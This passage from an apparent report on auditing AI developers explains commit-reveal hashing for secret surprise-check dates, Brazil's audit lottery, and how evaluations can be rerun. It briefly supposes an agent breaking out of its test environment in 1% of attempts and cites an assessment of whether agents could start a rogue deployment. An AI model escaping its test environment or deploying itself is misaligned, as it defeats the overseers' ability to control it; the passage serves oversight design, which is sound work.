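Dates are harder to verify, because publishing the seed in advance would reveal next month's visits. The auditor can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the seed, which fixes the seed without disclosing it, and reveal the seed later.

The auditor first publishes the audit policy, including the odds of a check, the length of any quiet period and the program that picks the dates. It then chooses a secret number and publishes the number's hash. After that, someone rolls dice in public. For each week, the program computes a value between 0 and 1 from the secret number, the dice roll and the date, and a check takes place if the value is below the published odds.

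The dice prevent the auditor from choosing a secret number that spares a developer it favors. With a 1/13 chance of a check each week, 35% of secret numbers would leave a given developer unchecked for a whole quarter, so without the dice the auditor would need only about three tries to find one. Because the auditor must publish the hash before the dice are rolled, it can't know which secret number would help. The developer sees the dice but not the secret number, so it can't calculate the dates of its checks.

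When the period ends, the auditor reveals the secret number. Anyone can then confirm that it matches the hash, run the program and compare the resulting dates with the actual visits. The auditor therefore can't hide a skipped visit, which provides the proof of commitment that the theory requires. If the auditor refuses to reveal the number, the rules should treat the auditor as having failed its own audit.

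The secret number must be much longer than Colorado's 20 digits, because a developer could try every possible number until one matched the hash. Twenty digits allow 10²⁰ possibilities. AI developers own 100,000 chips, and if each chip tested ten billion numbers a second, together they would try every possibility in about 28 hours. A random number with 78 digits has far too many possibilities for any such search.

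A single number for the whole year would also be risky, since one leak would expose every remaining date. The auditor could instead publish 52 hashes in January, one for each week, and reveal each number when its week is over. Outsiders would then learn of a skipped visit within days. If two organisations each held half of every number, an employee of one couldn't leak a date alone. But the organisations would have to combine the halves before a visit, and the method wouldn't show whether somebody then warned the developer.

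If the published policy leaves out a developer's riskiest internal system, outsiders can use the sealed numbers to verify only that the auditor followed an incomplete policy honestly.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil has used a lottery to choose which municipalities federal auditors examine for misuse of federal money. The main study of its effects covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020). Because the lottery picked some municipalities more than once, researchers could compare those that had been audited before with those facing their first audit.

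Avis, Ferraz and Finan found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. Because the municipalities were selected at random, these differences are unlikely to result from auditors choosing cleaner or dirtier places.

The average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal transfers. In a random sample of audit reports, 30% of the audited money had been diverted, which at that rate would be 4.5 million reais a year for the average municipality. Reducing that by 8% would save 360,000 reais. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* estimates a larger annual saving of 567,135 reais per municipality because it also counts the effect on mayors who learned from audits elsewhere.

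This is strong evidence that a government can run an audit lottery on a large scale and that the audits change behavior. It is weaker evidence about the effect of surprise, because the study didn't compare the lottery with audits on announced dates. An 8% reduction would also be disappointing for AI safety if the remaining 92% included the most dangerous practices. A lottery among six developers, rather than nearly 2,000 municipalities, would be too small to detect an effect of that size.

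### What a rerun can reproduce

Outsiders who have checked the draw may also want to check the result. How much of the evaluation they can repeat depends on what the auditor and the developer kept.

Outsiders can always repeat the draw exactly from the seed and the list. If the auditor kept the questions, answers and grading rules, outsiders can also regrade the answers without access to the model. Logs are especially useful because they can reveal problems that a table of final scores would not, such as leaked test data. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team found in its own logs that one setup for running agents had leaked test data, and removed that setup in December 2025.

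Shared logs can also save money, because several groups often pay to run the same tests on the same models. But an auditor with a private benchmark would have to delay sharing its logs until it had retired the questions.

Repeating the same questions requires the same model, which the developer may since have updated or withdrawn. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that a model can change significantly even during a 20-day evaluation before release, so the auditor may have tested a model quite different from the one customers receive. To make such changes detectable, the developer could lodge a hash of the model's weights at the time of the test and another at release. If the hashes differ, the original result may no longer apply.

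The developer could also agree to store the tested version until the period for appeals ends, even if it has withdrawn the model from sale. The auditor would need to keep the instructions, tools and settings too, because running the same model in different software isn't really the same test. One comparison of agent setups found that costs varied by a factor of 33 on identical tasks.

Even a perfect copy will give somewhat different answers, because models usually generate text partly at random. A second auditor should therefore compare success rates over many runs rather than expect a single dangerous action to recur. If an agent breaks out of its test environment in 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that 100 reruns will show no escape, so a rerun without one would not mean that the first auditor had made a mistake.

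Some checks can't be rerun. Staff who have been through a surprise alarm drill will expect another, and an incident involving thousands of agents and another company's live systems will not happen the same way twice. In these cases, outsiders can re-examine only the surviving records.

Broader assessments depend on judgment as well as records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combined test results, public sources and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to judge whether agents could start a rogue deployment. METR considers this kind of assessment suitable to repeat regularly, but a new round would cover newer models, so it could not confirm the old conclusion.

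In its later study of research speed at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A second team with the same access could reach a different estimate even if neither team made an error.
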